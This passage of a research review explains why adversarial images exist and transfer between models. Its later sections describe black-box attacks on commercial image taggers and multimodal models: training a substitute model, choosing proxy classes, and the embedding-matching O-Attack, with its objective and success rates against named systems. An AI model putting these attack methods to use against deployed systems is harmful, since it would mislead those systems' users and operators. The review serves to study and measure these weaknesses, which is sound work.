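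In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed fragile patterns from the training data instead of isolating them. They started with an adversarially trained classifier. For each training photo, they altered an unrelated photo until the two produced nearly the same values in the classifier's last layer before the label scores, then gave the altered photo the training photo's label. The new set should then contain mainly the patterns that the adversarially trained classifier used. A classifier with ordinary training on this set correctly labeled 85.4% of ordinary photos and 21.9% of adversarial images with an L2 budget of 0.5. Ordinary training on the original photos gave 95.3% and 0%. When the researchers built the set with an ordinary classifier instead, the results were 87.7% and 0%. Changing the training data alone can therefore make a classifier more or less fragile.

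### From shared patterns to transfer

If a fragile pattern is a property of the data, two models trained on separate samples of that data should both learn it, and a perturbation that reverses the pattern will fool both. On this view, the shared directions that Tramèr and colleagues counted correspond to non-robust features that both models use.

Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on the next-class version of the relabelled photos they had made with the ResNet-50. Each architecture's accuracy on ordinary photos shows how much it could learn from the patterns the ResNet-50 relied on. They also measured how often the ResNet-50's adversarial images fooled a normally trained classifier of each architecture. Architectures that learned more from the relabelled photos were fooled more often.

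The explanation predicts this result, but the result comes from only five architectures. An architecture that resembles a ResNet-50 in some other way might also do well at both. The result therefore links transfer to learnable patterns but doesn't show that the patterns are the only cause.

### Adversarial images that teach nothing

In August 2019, the online journal Distill published *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, which contains six comments on the paper, the researchers' replies, and an introduction by Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019). The most direct challenge was *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, in which Nakkiran (2019) made adversarial images that don't transfer between models and contain nothing a new classifier can use.

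PGD moves an image towards its target class, and some of that movement may add real signs of the class. An attack that turns a dog into a plane, for example, may make the picture a little bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. To avoid such changes, Nakkiran trained ten further networks of the same design as the source, each from a different random start, and minimised the sum

loss(f, x′, t) + average of loss(fᵢ, x′, y)

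where f is the source, the fᵢ are the ten other networks, t is the target label and y the true one. The first term pushes the source towards the wrong label. The second keeps the other ten on the right label, so it penalises any change that they would also take as a sign of the target class.

Nakkiran then tested whether the images transferred to a freshly trained network, and repeated the relabelling experiment with the next class as the label. The last two columns of the table describe a new network trained only on the relabelled images. "True label" is its accuracy on ordinary photos. "Next class" is how often it gave an ordinary photo the next label in the list, as a network would if it had learned from the visible objects.

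| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Fools the source | Same wrong label on a new network | Trained on the images: true label | Trained on the images: next class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ budget of 8 levels | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's method, same budget | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 budget of 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's method, same budget | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

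Nakkiran's images fooled the source network almost every time but hardly ever fooled a new network, even though it was not among the ten he had used. Training on these images taught a network to recognise the visible objects and give them the wrong names. Nakkiran concludes that some adversarial images contain useful features and others don't, and that the usual attacks happen to find those that do. His L2 budget was five times that of Ilyas and colleagues, so the two studies' accuracies are not directly comparable.

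Nakkiran also built a problem without any fragile pattern. The images are all black or all white, with a little random pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. On a scale from −1 for black to 1 for white, a simple linear classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it had memorised nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 was then enough to flip its label for almost any test image. The network had still been robust after its first pass through the data. It became fragile by bending its decision boundary around the mislabelled examples.

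Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accept these results. Their point was that fixing faults such as overfitting will not remove the problem as long as useful but fragile features exist. They had not meant to claim that every adversarial image exploits a useful feature, or that the data are the only cause of fragility. They also plotted Nakkiran's images on their graph of transfer against learning, and the new point fell on the same trend, with almost no transfer and almost no learning.

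Nakkiran's result fits their account of transfer, since he set out to remove signs of the target class and the transfer disappeared with them. But it is not independent proof, because his method removes those signs by making other networks keep labeling the image correctly, which also suppresses transfer directly.

Engstrom and colleagues say that classifiers trained on their next-class images learned the fragile patterns better than the visible objects. When Nakkiran repeated the experiment with ordinary PGD, this was true for the L2 attack but not for the L∞ attack. With L∞, the network gave the next-class label more often than the true one, which means it had learned the visible objects better. How strongly a classifier relies on fragile patterns may therefore depend on the attack that added them.

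### Other readings of the relabelling experiment

With random labels, a new classifier might also learn from robust features. A perturbation towards "cat" may make the picture look very slightly more like a cat, and since nothing else visible is related to the label, the classifier could learn from this trace. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this with ten linear features that provably resist small perturbations. A linear classifier trained on the random-label set using only those features got 23.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photos right. More complex robust features might leak too, so the full effect could be larger.

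On the next-class set, the same test gave 6.8%, which is below chance, so Goh found no leakage. The robust features in those photos still indicate the original object, and a small perturbation cannot reverse them. The 43.7% in the next-class experiment is therefore stronger evidence than the higher figure for random labels.

Another objection concerns the definition of a non-robust feature. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) describes how to make such a feature by adding a useful robust feature, such as a reliable measure of ear shape, to a useless fragile one, such as meaningless noise. The sum predicts the label because of the ears, and an attacker can reverse it by changing the noise, which carries no information. Nakkiran objects that this can be done with any data, so the definition applies to every data set and reveals nothing about a particular one. Engstrom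 and colleagues agree that a more precise definition is needed, but reply that such features could not have produced their results. In the next-class set, the ears would still belong to the original animal, so a new classifier would connect them with the wrong label and fail on ordinary photos.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are not perturbed. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes, to an accuracy of 63.1%, and used it to label the 50,000 training photos. He then discarded every photo it had labelled correctly. A new network trained on the remaining 18,768 mislabelled photos got 49.7% of the test photos right, although it had never seen a correct label.

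In a stranger version, a network that could read handwritten digits labelled pictures of clothes as digits, calling a dress an "8", for example. A new network trained only on these labelled pictures then read 91% of ordinary digits correctly. Wallace explains both results as distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another from its answers. In both experiments, the labels carry information about how the first model works, even when they are wrong.

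Engstrom and colleagues reply that this is close to their own explanation. The experiment works between different architectures, so the new model cannot be copying the source model's parameters and must be learning the features it uses. Nakkiran's images are also evidence against distillation as a complete explanation. The source model gives them their assigned labels about 99% of the time, as it does with PGD images, but a new model learns nothing useful from them. What the labels are based on therefore matters, as well as whether they match the source model's predictions.

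A different comment in Distill supports the original claim. Engstrom and colleagues report that Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer trained models on only the high-frequency component of photos, the fine detail that looks meaningless to people, and that these models still learned to classify. No attack was involved, so the predictive patterns must already have been in the photos.

### Useful for what?

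"Useful" in this account means useful for predicting labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether non-robust features also help with training that uses no labels. They tested contrastive learning, which teaches a model to give similar embeddings to different versions of one picture; masked image modelling, which teaches it to fill in hidden parts; and diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. Non-robust features were of little use for all three, whereas robust and natural features carried over well. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training.

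This limits the explanation of transfer but does not contradict it. Most of the source and victim models in transfer tests learned from labels, so they could still share the same shortcuts. But a tagger whose vision encoder learned in another way may not have those shortcuts, so perturbations made on an ordinary classifier should transfer to it less well. Li and colleagues also found that encoders trained on robust features without labels were still mostly easy to attack, so removing the shortcuts from the data does not make every kind of model resistant to attack.

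### Small parts of visible objects

A non-robust feature could be an artefact, such as a faint texture that happens to accompany one class in a particular dataset. It could also be a small part of something people see, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) argue in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that many non-robust features are of this second kind. A small perturbation can alter such a detail enough to affect the classifier while leaving the rest of the animal unchanged.

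To test this, they trained classifiers on relabelled photos, as Ilyas and colleagues had done, so the classifiers should have learned mainly fragile features. They then tested these classifiers on images rebuilt from the inner values of adversarially trained networks. Only robust features should reveal the class in these images, so if fragile features were separate artefacts, classifiers that relied on them would do no better than chance.

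With random labels, the classifier got 21% to 23% of the rebuilt CIFAR-10 images right, where chance is 10%, and 24% to 31% on a nine-class version of ImageNet, where chance is 11%. Leakage of robust features could explain some of this accuracy, so the researchers also used fixed swaps of the classes. Those classifiers got 11% to 14% on CIFAR-10 and 22% to 24% on ImageNet. The visible objects should have led these classifiers to wrong answers, so even a result slightly above chance suggests that some fragile features are tied to robust ones. But the effect on CIFAR-10 is small, and most of what these classifiers had learned did not carry over to the rebuilt images.

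The relabelling experiment also worked less well here. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photos was 46.8% with random labels and 21.9% with fixed swaps, compared with 63.3% and 43.7% in the original study. Both new results are above chance, but how much accuracy fragile features can provide evidently varies with the setup.

### Slightly robust source models

If every classifier relies on some parts of visible objects, an attack on those parts should transfer well. But an ordinary source model also has many other weaknesses, some of which no other model shares. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021), Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon therefore used source models adversarially trained with a very small budget. They made targeted images from 1,000 ImageNet photos, using an L∞ budget of 16 levels and 300 steps with momentum, random image changes and gradient smoothing. All the source models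 were ResNet-50s and differed only in the L2 budget used in training.

The table shows how often each victim gave the chosen label:

| Victim model | Ordinary source | Source trained with budget 0.1 | Source trained with budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| Inception v3 | 43.6% | 73.1% | 55.0% |
| ResNet-50 v2 | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
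| EfficientNet-B4 | 39.6% | 68.9% | 53.6% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

An L2 budget of 0.1 changes a photo of 224 by 224 pixels by an average of less than a tenth of a level per value, but it raised the success rate on VGG-16 from 40% to almost 79%. Sources more robust than this did worse against the convolutional victims. Springer and colleagues suggest that a very robust source ignores many fragile features on which ordinary victims depend, so an attack on it doesn't change those features. The best source against ViT and CLIP was more robust than the best one against the convolutional victims.

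CLIP was trained on captions rather than ImageNet labels. Adversarial images made with an ordinary ResNet-50 almost never made CLIP give the chosen label, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that non-robust features are tied to a way of training. But CLIP is also a transformer, and ViT, a transformer that was trained on labels, was nearly as hard to fool. The difference in design between transformers and ResNet-50 could therefore explain much of the result.

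Newer attack methods have narrowed the advantage. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the best targeted attack reached similar or higher success rates using an ordinary ResNet-50 as the source model, although the two studies used different photos and attacked different models.

Springer and colleagues also examined whether an attack changes the same features in both models. They altered a photo until it produced nearly the same values as a quite different target photo in the source's last layer before the label scores. Then they measured the cosine similarity between the two photos in the corresponding layer of the victim. With VGG-16 as the victim, the average was 0.33 for an ordinary source, 0.53 for a source trained with a budget of 0.1 and 0.33 for one trained with a budget of 5. With ViT, the averages were 0.07, 0.20 and 0.09.

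A slightly robust source model therefore seems to share more features with other models than an ordinary or very robust one does. Springer and colleagues infer that two ordinary classifiers may have few features in common, and that adversarial images transfer between them because those few include some especially vulnerable ones. On this account, models learn only some of the same fragile patterns.

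Adversarial training also smooths the source model's loss, and in other studies perturbations transfer better from models with a smoother loss. A smoother loss could make good perturbations easier to find in both tests, so neither test can separate its effect from that of shared features.

### Many concepts in too little space

Work on superposition attributes the fragility to how a network stores what it has learned, rather than to the patterns themselves. A layer that outputs 512 numbers has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other. If the network stores more concepts than that, some of their directions must partly overlap. This usually causes little trouble, because any one photo contains only a few of the concepts.

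Let aᵢ be the strength of concept i in a photo and vᵢ its direction, with a length of 1. When the network reads off concept j, it gets

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the other concepts. Suppose that fifty of them each overlap with "dog" by 0.1. If an attacker raises each by only 0.1, the reading for "dog" goes up by 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5, although the photo contains no dog and no single concept has changed much.

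Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, studied small networks trained to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. The more features a network packed in, the easier it was to attack. Adversarial training reduced this packing, which is called superposition. For a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, they could estimate superposition only indirectly, from how well a second network split the internal values into separate concepts. The split worked better for adversarially trained versions, which suggests less overlap. Adversarial images made with PGD also activated 2.8 times as many concepts as ordinary photos in the last stage of the network.

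Gorton and Lewis think superposition may be the main cause of adversarial images. They acknowledge that they cannot directly change the amount of superposition in a real network, so they cannot measure how much of the network's fragility superposition causes. Their explanation for the relabelling experiment is that a perturbation contains overlapping traces of useful concepts.

### When networks store concepts in the same way

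Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, apply the idea to transfer. Their small networks receive evidence for several classes and must say which class has the most. All the information has to pass through a narrow middle layer, so the classes overlap there. In this linear network, the best perturbation for changing class j into class k is

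δ ∝ Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

where W turns the input into the values of the middle layer and wⱼ and wₖ are the directions in which the network reads off the two classes. Perturbations found by PGD had a cosine of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction. When the middle layer had as many numbers as there were classes, the classes no longer overlapped, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example.

Two networks need not use identical directions for the same perturbation to work on both. If one arrangement is a rotated copy of the other, all the overlaps are the same, and so is the best perturbation. Whether training leads to the same arrangement depends on the data. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starts on three kinds of input:

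- When the classes occurred independently, each network arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred.
- When the classes tended to occur in fixed pairs, 33% transferred.
- When each class tended to occur with its neighbours in a ring, almost all the networks arrived at the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

The evidence from image classifiers is less direct. The researchers trained small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the label scores. They used the overlap between classes to predict how an attack that turns, for example, a truck into a car would affect the scores for the other eight classes. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the narrow layer had only two numbers, but 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. The network with two numbers labeled only 58.7% of ordinary photos correctly, compared with 89.3% for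 the one with ten, so the theory worked best on a classifier too inaccurate for practical use.

Without a narrow layer, the correlation rose from 0.14 with weak weight decay, a common form of regularisation, to 0.79 with strong weight decay. Strong weight decay made the network use fewer dimensions, and Stevinson and colleagues warn that standard regularisation may therefore create weaknesses. Tanay and Griffin had found the opposite in linear classifiers, where stronger regularisation reduced the tilt of the boundary. Both findings could be right if regularisation smooths a network and also crowds its concepts together.

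Networks trained from different random starts arranged the CIFAR-10 classes similarly, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99 between their patterns of overlap. On this account, transfer would require similar arrangements, but the rates of 5%, 33% and 98% come from the artificial task. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, not that every adversarial image depends on it.

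### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations overlap because they all start from the data. Ilyas and colleagues argue that the data contain fragile patterns that different models learn. According to Stevinson and colleagues, different models store concepts in similar ways because those concepts occur together in the data. They add that the same concept can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other concepts it overlaps with.

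Widening an image classifier while keeping its data and accuracy the same would be one way to separate the two explanations. If fragile patterns in the data are the cause, the wider classifier should still learn them, and adversarial images should still transfer to it. If overlap is the cause, both its fragility and the transfer should decline. Both declined in the artificial task, but its data contained none of the fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues describe. In large image classifiers, it is hard to confirm that widening has reduced the overlap, because a network may not use all the dimensions available to it.

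Researchers could run another test by repeating the relabelling experiment with perturbations computed only from the overlaps in a source network. They would train a new network on the relabelled images and test it on ordinary photos. If the new network learned nothing, the perturbations would resemble Nakkiran's, and overlap alone could not explain the results of Ilyas and colleagues. If it learned to classify the photos, that would support Gorton and Lewis's claim that overlapping concepts leave useful traces.

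The evidence on whether shared representations explain transfer is mixed. Springer and colleagues found more transfer between models whose inner features were more alike, whereas *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* found that attacks on pixels generally transfer whether or not two models arrange their representations similarly. The most informative test would use pairs of models that are equally accurate but store concepts differently. It would have to compare how the concepts overlap, because a rotated arrangement has the same overlaps but may look different when inner values are compared directly.

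## Do adversarial images fool commercial taggers and multimodal models?

An attacker who targets a commercial tagger usually knows neither the model behind it nor its training data, and may not have a complete list of its labels. Researchers have fooled such services under these conditions since 2016. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also fooled ten commercial multimodal models, without querying any of them while computing the images. On average, 77% of attempts made a model describe the picture the attacker intended instead of the one it was shown. However, they allowed changes of up to 16 levels per pixel value and accepted descriptions that only roughly matched the intended picture.

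### Training a substitute model

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, attacked classifiers that ran on the servers of Amazon, Google and a company called MetaMind. They could not compute the gradient of a hosted classifier, so they trained a model of their own to imitate it. Liu and colleagues outline the method, which works as follows:

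1. Generate a set of synthetic images.
2. Send them to the victim model and record the label it returns for each.
3. Train a substitute model on the images with those labels.
4. Compute adversarial images on the substitute and send them to the victim.

The labels do not have to be correct, because the aim is to copy the victim's decision boundary. If the victim classifies a 4 as a 9, the substitute should learn to do the same. This is a form of distillation, which Wallace proposed as an explanation for the relabelling experiment.

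The attack worked on all three services, but under easier conditions than someone attacking a photo tagger would face. It used simple images, such as handwritten digits and traffic signs. As Liu and colleagues point out, Papernot and colleagues also controlled the training data, so only the model and its training process were hidden from them. A tagger for everyday photos can return a far greater variety of labels, and a substitute model would probably need many more queries to learn them.

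### The Clarifai test

Without training a substitute model, Liu and colleagues uploaded images they had already made for ImageNet networks to Clarifai, a company that sells image tagging. They knew nothing about Clarifai's models or training data, and its tags differed from the ImageNet labels.

They first submitted their 100 original photos and judged all the returned tags to be correct. They then submitted 400 adversarial images, half of them untargeted and half targeted. In each half, 100 images came from VGG-16 alone and 100 from an ensemble of four networks. Most of the untargeted images fooled Clarifai. The results for the targeted images were as follows:

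| Source of the targeted images | Average distortion | Tags unrelated to the photo | Tags close to the chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 23.6 | 57% | 2% |
| Four networks | 30.7 | 76% | 18% |

One photo showed rose hips, the red fruits of a rose bush. Clarifai tagged the original "fruit", "fall", "food", "little" and "wildlife". The researchers chose "stupa", a dome-shaped Buddhist monument, as the target label, and Clarifai tagged the altered photo "Buddha", "gold", "temple", "celebration" and "artistic". These tags don't include "stupa", but the attack had clearly moved the image towards the target's subject. The researchers also altered a photo of a dog sled to make the source networks classify it as rose hips, and Clarifai tagged it "cherry", "branch", "fruit", "food" and "season".

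These lists may overstate the attack's success. Liu and colleagues show only five tags per image and sort them first by rarity and then by confidence, so common tags appear last or not at all. A reader cannot tell whether Clarifai also gave the altered rose hips a tag such as "food" with high confidence. The researchers also judged for themselves which tags were unrelated to the photo and which were close to the target.

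The ensemble images did better on both counts, but they were also more distorted, which probably explains part of the difference in unrelated tags. The extra distortion is less likely to explain the increase from 2% to 18%, since larger distortions had hardly helped single-source targeted images on the ImageNet networks. Liu and colleagues also did not report how Clarifai tagged photos with random noise of the same strength. Noise alone could have caused some unrelated tags, but it is unlikely to make Clarifai tag a photo of rose hips as a temple.

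ResNet-152, which was left out of this ensemble, gave the same images the exact chosen label 38% of the time. The 18% on Clarifai is lower, even though a tag only had to be close to that label, but it is still high for a service with unknown models and a different vocabulary.

### When the victim has different labels

The Clarifai attack succeeded partly by luck, because the researchers did not check beforehand how Clarifai would tag a picture of a stupa. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have...*, by Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, describes a systematic way to choose the target, which lets an attacker aim for a label that the source model does not have.

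The attacker first sends the victim model ordinary photos from each of the source model's classes and records the labels it returns in a table. A classifier must assign one of its own labels even to an object it wasn't trained to recognize, and those labels show which classes it treats as similar. Suppose the victim labels 70 of 100 beetle photos "spider", 20 "lizard" and 10 "snake", but only 2 of 100 boat photos "spider". To make the victim label an image "spider", the attacker would then use "beetle" as a proxy and push the image towards that class on the source model.

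The attacker does this step once, before making any adversarial images, using few queries and only the victim's top label for each photo. Most real correspondences were as intuitive as this one. Victim models often labelled beetles and other insects "spider", and trains and boats "large vehicle". Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that related classes share shapes, such as thin jointed legs, and textures, such as the scales of lizards and snakes.

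They then compared two ways of pushing an image towards the proxy. The simpler one lowers the source model's loss for the proxy label, like an ordinary targeted attack. The other uses the values inside the network. For each of several layers ℓ, the attacker trains a small extra classifier that estimates the probability p that the layer's values fℓ come from a photo of the proxy class. The attack then maximises

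average over ℓ of p(proxy | fℓ(x + δ)) + η · ‖fℓ(x + δ) − fℓ(x)‖ / ‖fℓ(x)‖

The first term makes the inner values resemble those of a beetle photo. The second term moves them away from the values of the original photo, and η sets the weight of this second term.

To test the method, Inkawhich and colleagues grouped ImageNet categories into 30 broad classes and gave 15 to the source models and the other 15 to the victims. In the easier version, both sides had some kinds of dog, cat and vehicle, though never the same kinds. In the harder version, all the dogs were on the source side and all the cats and road vehicles were on the victim side. A third test used ImageNet models to attack models that recognise 365 types of place, and the two sets of models had about ten classes in common. The budget was 16 levels in all three tests.

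In every test, attacks could reliably make the victim assign some labels that the source models lacked. The attack on inner values generally transferred better than the one on the proxy label. Inkawhich and colleagues expected this, since knowing exactly where the source's decision boundaries lie helps little when the victim separates different classes. But an attacker can't choose just any label, because there is no good proxy for a target that resembles no source class.

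For a service like Clarifai, the same table would show in advance which ImageNet class leads to the tag "temple". The table would be harder to build for a tagger that returns several tags per photo, because a broad tag such as "outdoors" would match many classes.

### Matching embeddings instead of labels

A multimodal model can write any text, so attackers usually pick a target picture instead of a target label. In one example from Nie and colleagues, the original photo shows a butterfly and the target picture a person in bed with cats. The attacker alters the butterfly photo until several public vision encoders give it nearly the same embedding as the bedroom picture. If the victim's vision encoder also places the two close together, its language model receives embeddings typical of a bedroom and describes a bedroom. DeepSeek-VL2, one of the victims, described the altered photo as "A man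 sleeping in bed surrounded by cats."

In its basic form, the attack looks for the perturbation δ that maximises

(1/M) Σ cos(fₘ(x + δ), fₘ(t)), with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε

where f₁ to f_M are the source encoders and t is the target picture. M-Attack, published in 2025, uses this approach with three versions of CLIP, and also crops and resizes the images at random at each step.

Nie and colleagues use the same three encoders in their own method, O-Attack, but change what it optimises. They add captions, since CLIP places pictures and text in a shared space. A language model writes five captions for the original photo and five for the target picture. The attack then raises the difference

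cos(altered photo, target caption) − cos(altered photo, original caption)

so it moves the photo away from its own description as well as towards the new one.

O-Attack also uses several layers of each encoder instead of only the last. Nie and colleagues chose these layers after comparing how different networks arrange the same 1,000 photos. They used a measure called centered kernel alignment, or CKA:

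CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Each row of X contains one network's inner values for one photo. Y contains the other network's values for the same photos, and both have an average of zero. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two sets of values differ only by rotation and overall size, whereas comparing the values directly would make rotated copies look different.

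The largest CLIP encoder and the vision encoder of InternVL-3.5, an open multimodal model, were more similar in some late layers than in their final layers. An attack that compares only final outputs therefore misses some of what the encoders share. O-Attack uses the last 15 layers of the largest encoder and the last four of each smaller one. The comparison covered only two victim models, and Nie and colleagues acknowledge that high CKA similarity does not guarantee transfer.

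O-Attack also addresses a weakness of averaging that affected the ensembles of Liu and colleagues. Suppose one image has similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 to the target on three encoders, and another has 0.6 on all three. Both average 0.6, but the first hardly affects the third encoder. O-Attack subtracts a penalty proportional to the variance of the similarities, which is 0.127 for the first image and 0 for the second, so the second scores higher. It also switches off small random parts of the encoders at each step, which makes the perturbation less dependent on the details of any one network.

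The captions contribute more than the random switching. On six commercial models, the complete method succeeded 81.4% of the time on average, compared with 71.2% without the random switching, 64.2% without the captions and 39.7% for M-Attack. With a single CLIP encoder as the source, O-Attack still reached 60.0%. Making one image takes about four minutes on a high-end consumer graphics card, so one card could produce roughly 350 images a day.

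### Success rates on recent models

Nie and colleagues tested seven attacks on 24 multimodal models. They paired 1,000 photos from the 2017 competition set that many transfer studies use with 1,000 target pictures from MS-COCO. The table gives the percentage success rates of three attacks on the ten models they class as commercial frontier models. M-Attack-V2 is a 2026 successor to M-Attack that uses four CLIP encoders.

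| Victim model | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | O-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1 | 46.5 | 77.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.8 | 76.4 | 81.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 38.2 | 66.7 | 80.9 |
| Grok | 37.6 | 79.6 | 85.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 40.9 | 77.9 | 83.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 49.5 | 67.8 | 79.7 |
| MiniMax M3 | 23.9 | 51.4 | 64.6 |
| GLM-4.6V | 52.2 | 83.0 | 84.7 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 31.1 | 59.8 | 62.3 |
| Step 3.7 Flash | 17.0 | 46.3 | 70.6 |
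| Average | 36.2 | 65.5 | 77.1 |

O-Attack averaged 81.7% on the other 14 models, ranging from 49.2% on ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Lite to 95.5% on LLaVA v1.6, an older open model. It reached 73.1% on Amazon's Nova 2 Lite.

Some of the models attacked were arguably not frontier models. The Gemini model was a preview of a lightweight version, and the Claude model was a Sonnet, not the larger Opus. It is unclear which Grok model was tested, because it is listed as Grok 4.3 in the results but as Grok 4.1 Fast in the list of versions.

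By October 2026, developers had also released successors to several of them. OpenAI introduced its new flagship in *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), and ASCII.jp covered Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same month in *Anthropic announces 'Claude Sonnet 5.5'*. iClarified reported version 3.8 of Google's Flash series in *Google Launches Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* (September 2026), and 9to5Mac reported a new Grok in *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6* (August 2026). Nie and colleagues tested none of these newer models, and they warn against applying results from one version of a model to another.

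M-Attack's inventors reported success rates of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1 in the title of their paper, but Nie and colleagues measured 29.1% for the same attack on GPT-5.4. The two studies may have differed in other ways, but an attack that works on one generation of models evidently can't be assumed to work as well on the next. O-Attack recovered most of the lost success rate with the same source encoders, so GPT-5.4 was still vulnerable to images made on CLIP.

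More powerful models and longer reasoning did not remove the problem either. The language part can reason only about what the vision encoder passes on. In a smaller test, Nie and colleagues attacked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at five levels of reasoning effort. O-Attack's success rate on GPT-5.5 was 64% without reasoning and 70% with high effort. The six-point difference may be due to chance, but extra reasoning was clearly not a reliable defence.

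The budget had a much larger effect. Averaged over GPT-5.4, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Qwen and Kimi, the success rate was 81.4% at 16 levels, 67.3% at 12 and 47.7% at 8. Kimi's rate fell from 79.7% to 25% and Claude's from 81.6% to 40%, while GPT-5.4's fell only to 52%. The individual models' rates at the smaller budgets are all whole percentages, which suggests a smaller sample. With 100 images per model, a measured rate of 50% could be off by about ten points in either direction. Even so, making the change harder to see considerably lowers the attack's success rate.

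### How another model scores success

A photo can be described correctly in many ways, so a program can't just compare two labels. In the tests by Nie and colleagues, the model under attack describes both the adversarial image and the target picture. A language model then rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and the attack counts as a success if the score is above 0.5.

The threshold is fairly low. Under the scoring instructions, a score of 0.5 to 0.7 means the same subject with missing details or a different perspective, and 0.8 to 0.9 means the same subject with closely related descriptions. The judge also ignores differences in wording and minor details. O-Attack's average score on the ten commercial models was 0.65, so many of its successes must have been only partial matches. When Nie and colleagues raised the threshold, success rates fell, reaching nearly zero for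 many models at the strictest settings.

The judge gave COA, one of the weaker attacks in the comparison, an average score of 0.025 on the same ten models, and COA succeeded only 0.6% of the time. Chance resemblances between unrelated pictures therefore cannot explain O-Attack's 77.1%.

The score also doesn't measure whether the victim model still recognises the original photo. In one example, the attack altered a picture of a toy fire engine to resemble geese on water. Claude described two Canada geese swimming in front of a red and yellow floating platform, which was presumably the fire engine. Gemini described a "surreal, composite image" with a duck on top of a toy-like structure. In another example, the attack altered a picture of a motorboat to resemble sheep. Several models mentioned sheep in a vehicle, and some also read the boat's brand name, Yamaha.

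For a tagger, such a mixture could mean a wrong tag next to a correct one, as when Google tagged the disguised skiing photo both "Dog" and "Snow". That is enough for an attacker who wants a photo to turn up in a search for sheep, but not for one who wants to keep it out of a search for boats.

In a separate test, Nie and colleagues asked six commercial models questions about the original photos. They scored the answers against known ones, allowing partial credit, instead of relying on a judge's opinion of similarity. Average accuracy fell from 60.7% on unaltered photos to 16.1% on O-Attack's images. For GPT-5.4 it fell from 69.6% to 21.9%, and for Claude from 45.2% to 7.4%.

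Some images in this test also apparently hid the original subject without replacing it with the intended one. M-Attack produced the target description in about 40% of attempts on these six models, but it cut accuracy on the questions by more than half, to 29.3%. The two tests used different photos, so the figures can't be combined exactly, but accuracy should have stayed above 36% if the other 60% of images had been harmless.

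The counts in the Clarifai test depended on the researchers' own opinion, not an automatic judge. Asking people who don't know which attack produced which tags is more reliable than relying on either the researchers or a language model. But a language model at least applies the same written instructions to thousands of descriptions, and other researchers can repeat its scoring with a stricter threshold.

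### How much depends on the vision encoder

If an attack works mainly by shifting embeddings, the victim model's vision encoder should matter more than its language model. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) provides evidence for this from white-box attacks on LLaVA, a family of open models that combine CLIP with a language model.

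They computed the perturbations on the complete model, using the loss of the text it generates. At a budget of 8 levels, its captions' CIDEr score, which measures how closely a caption matches those written by people, fell from 100 to 5. A stronger version of the attack reduced the score to 1 and LLaVA's accuracy on questions about photos from 54.6% to zero. Targeted attacks, where the model had to produce a particular caption, succeeded close to 100% of the time even at 4 levels, although this test used only 25 photos with three target captions each.

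Malik and colleagues conclude that the error enters mainly through the vision encoder, even though the attack had access to the whole model. When they replaced CLIP with an encoder trained to resist attacks, the captions under the strong attack scored 42 instead of 1. The comparison is imperfect because they also retrained the connection to the language model for each encoder.

They also added random noise to adversarial images and measured the effect on the embeddings. Without noise, CLIP's embeddings of the adversarial image and the original had an average cosine similarity of 0.53. With enough noise, the similarity rose to 0.71 and the model's answers improved considerably. Telling the model in the prompt that the image might have been manipulated helped only marginally. The much larger gain from repairing the embeddings fits their conclusion.

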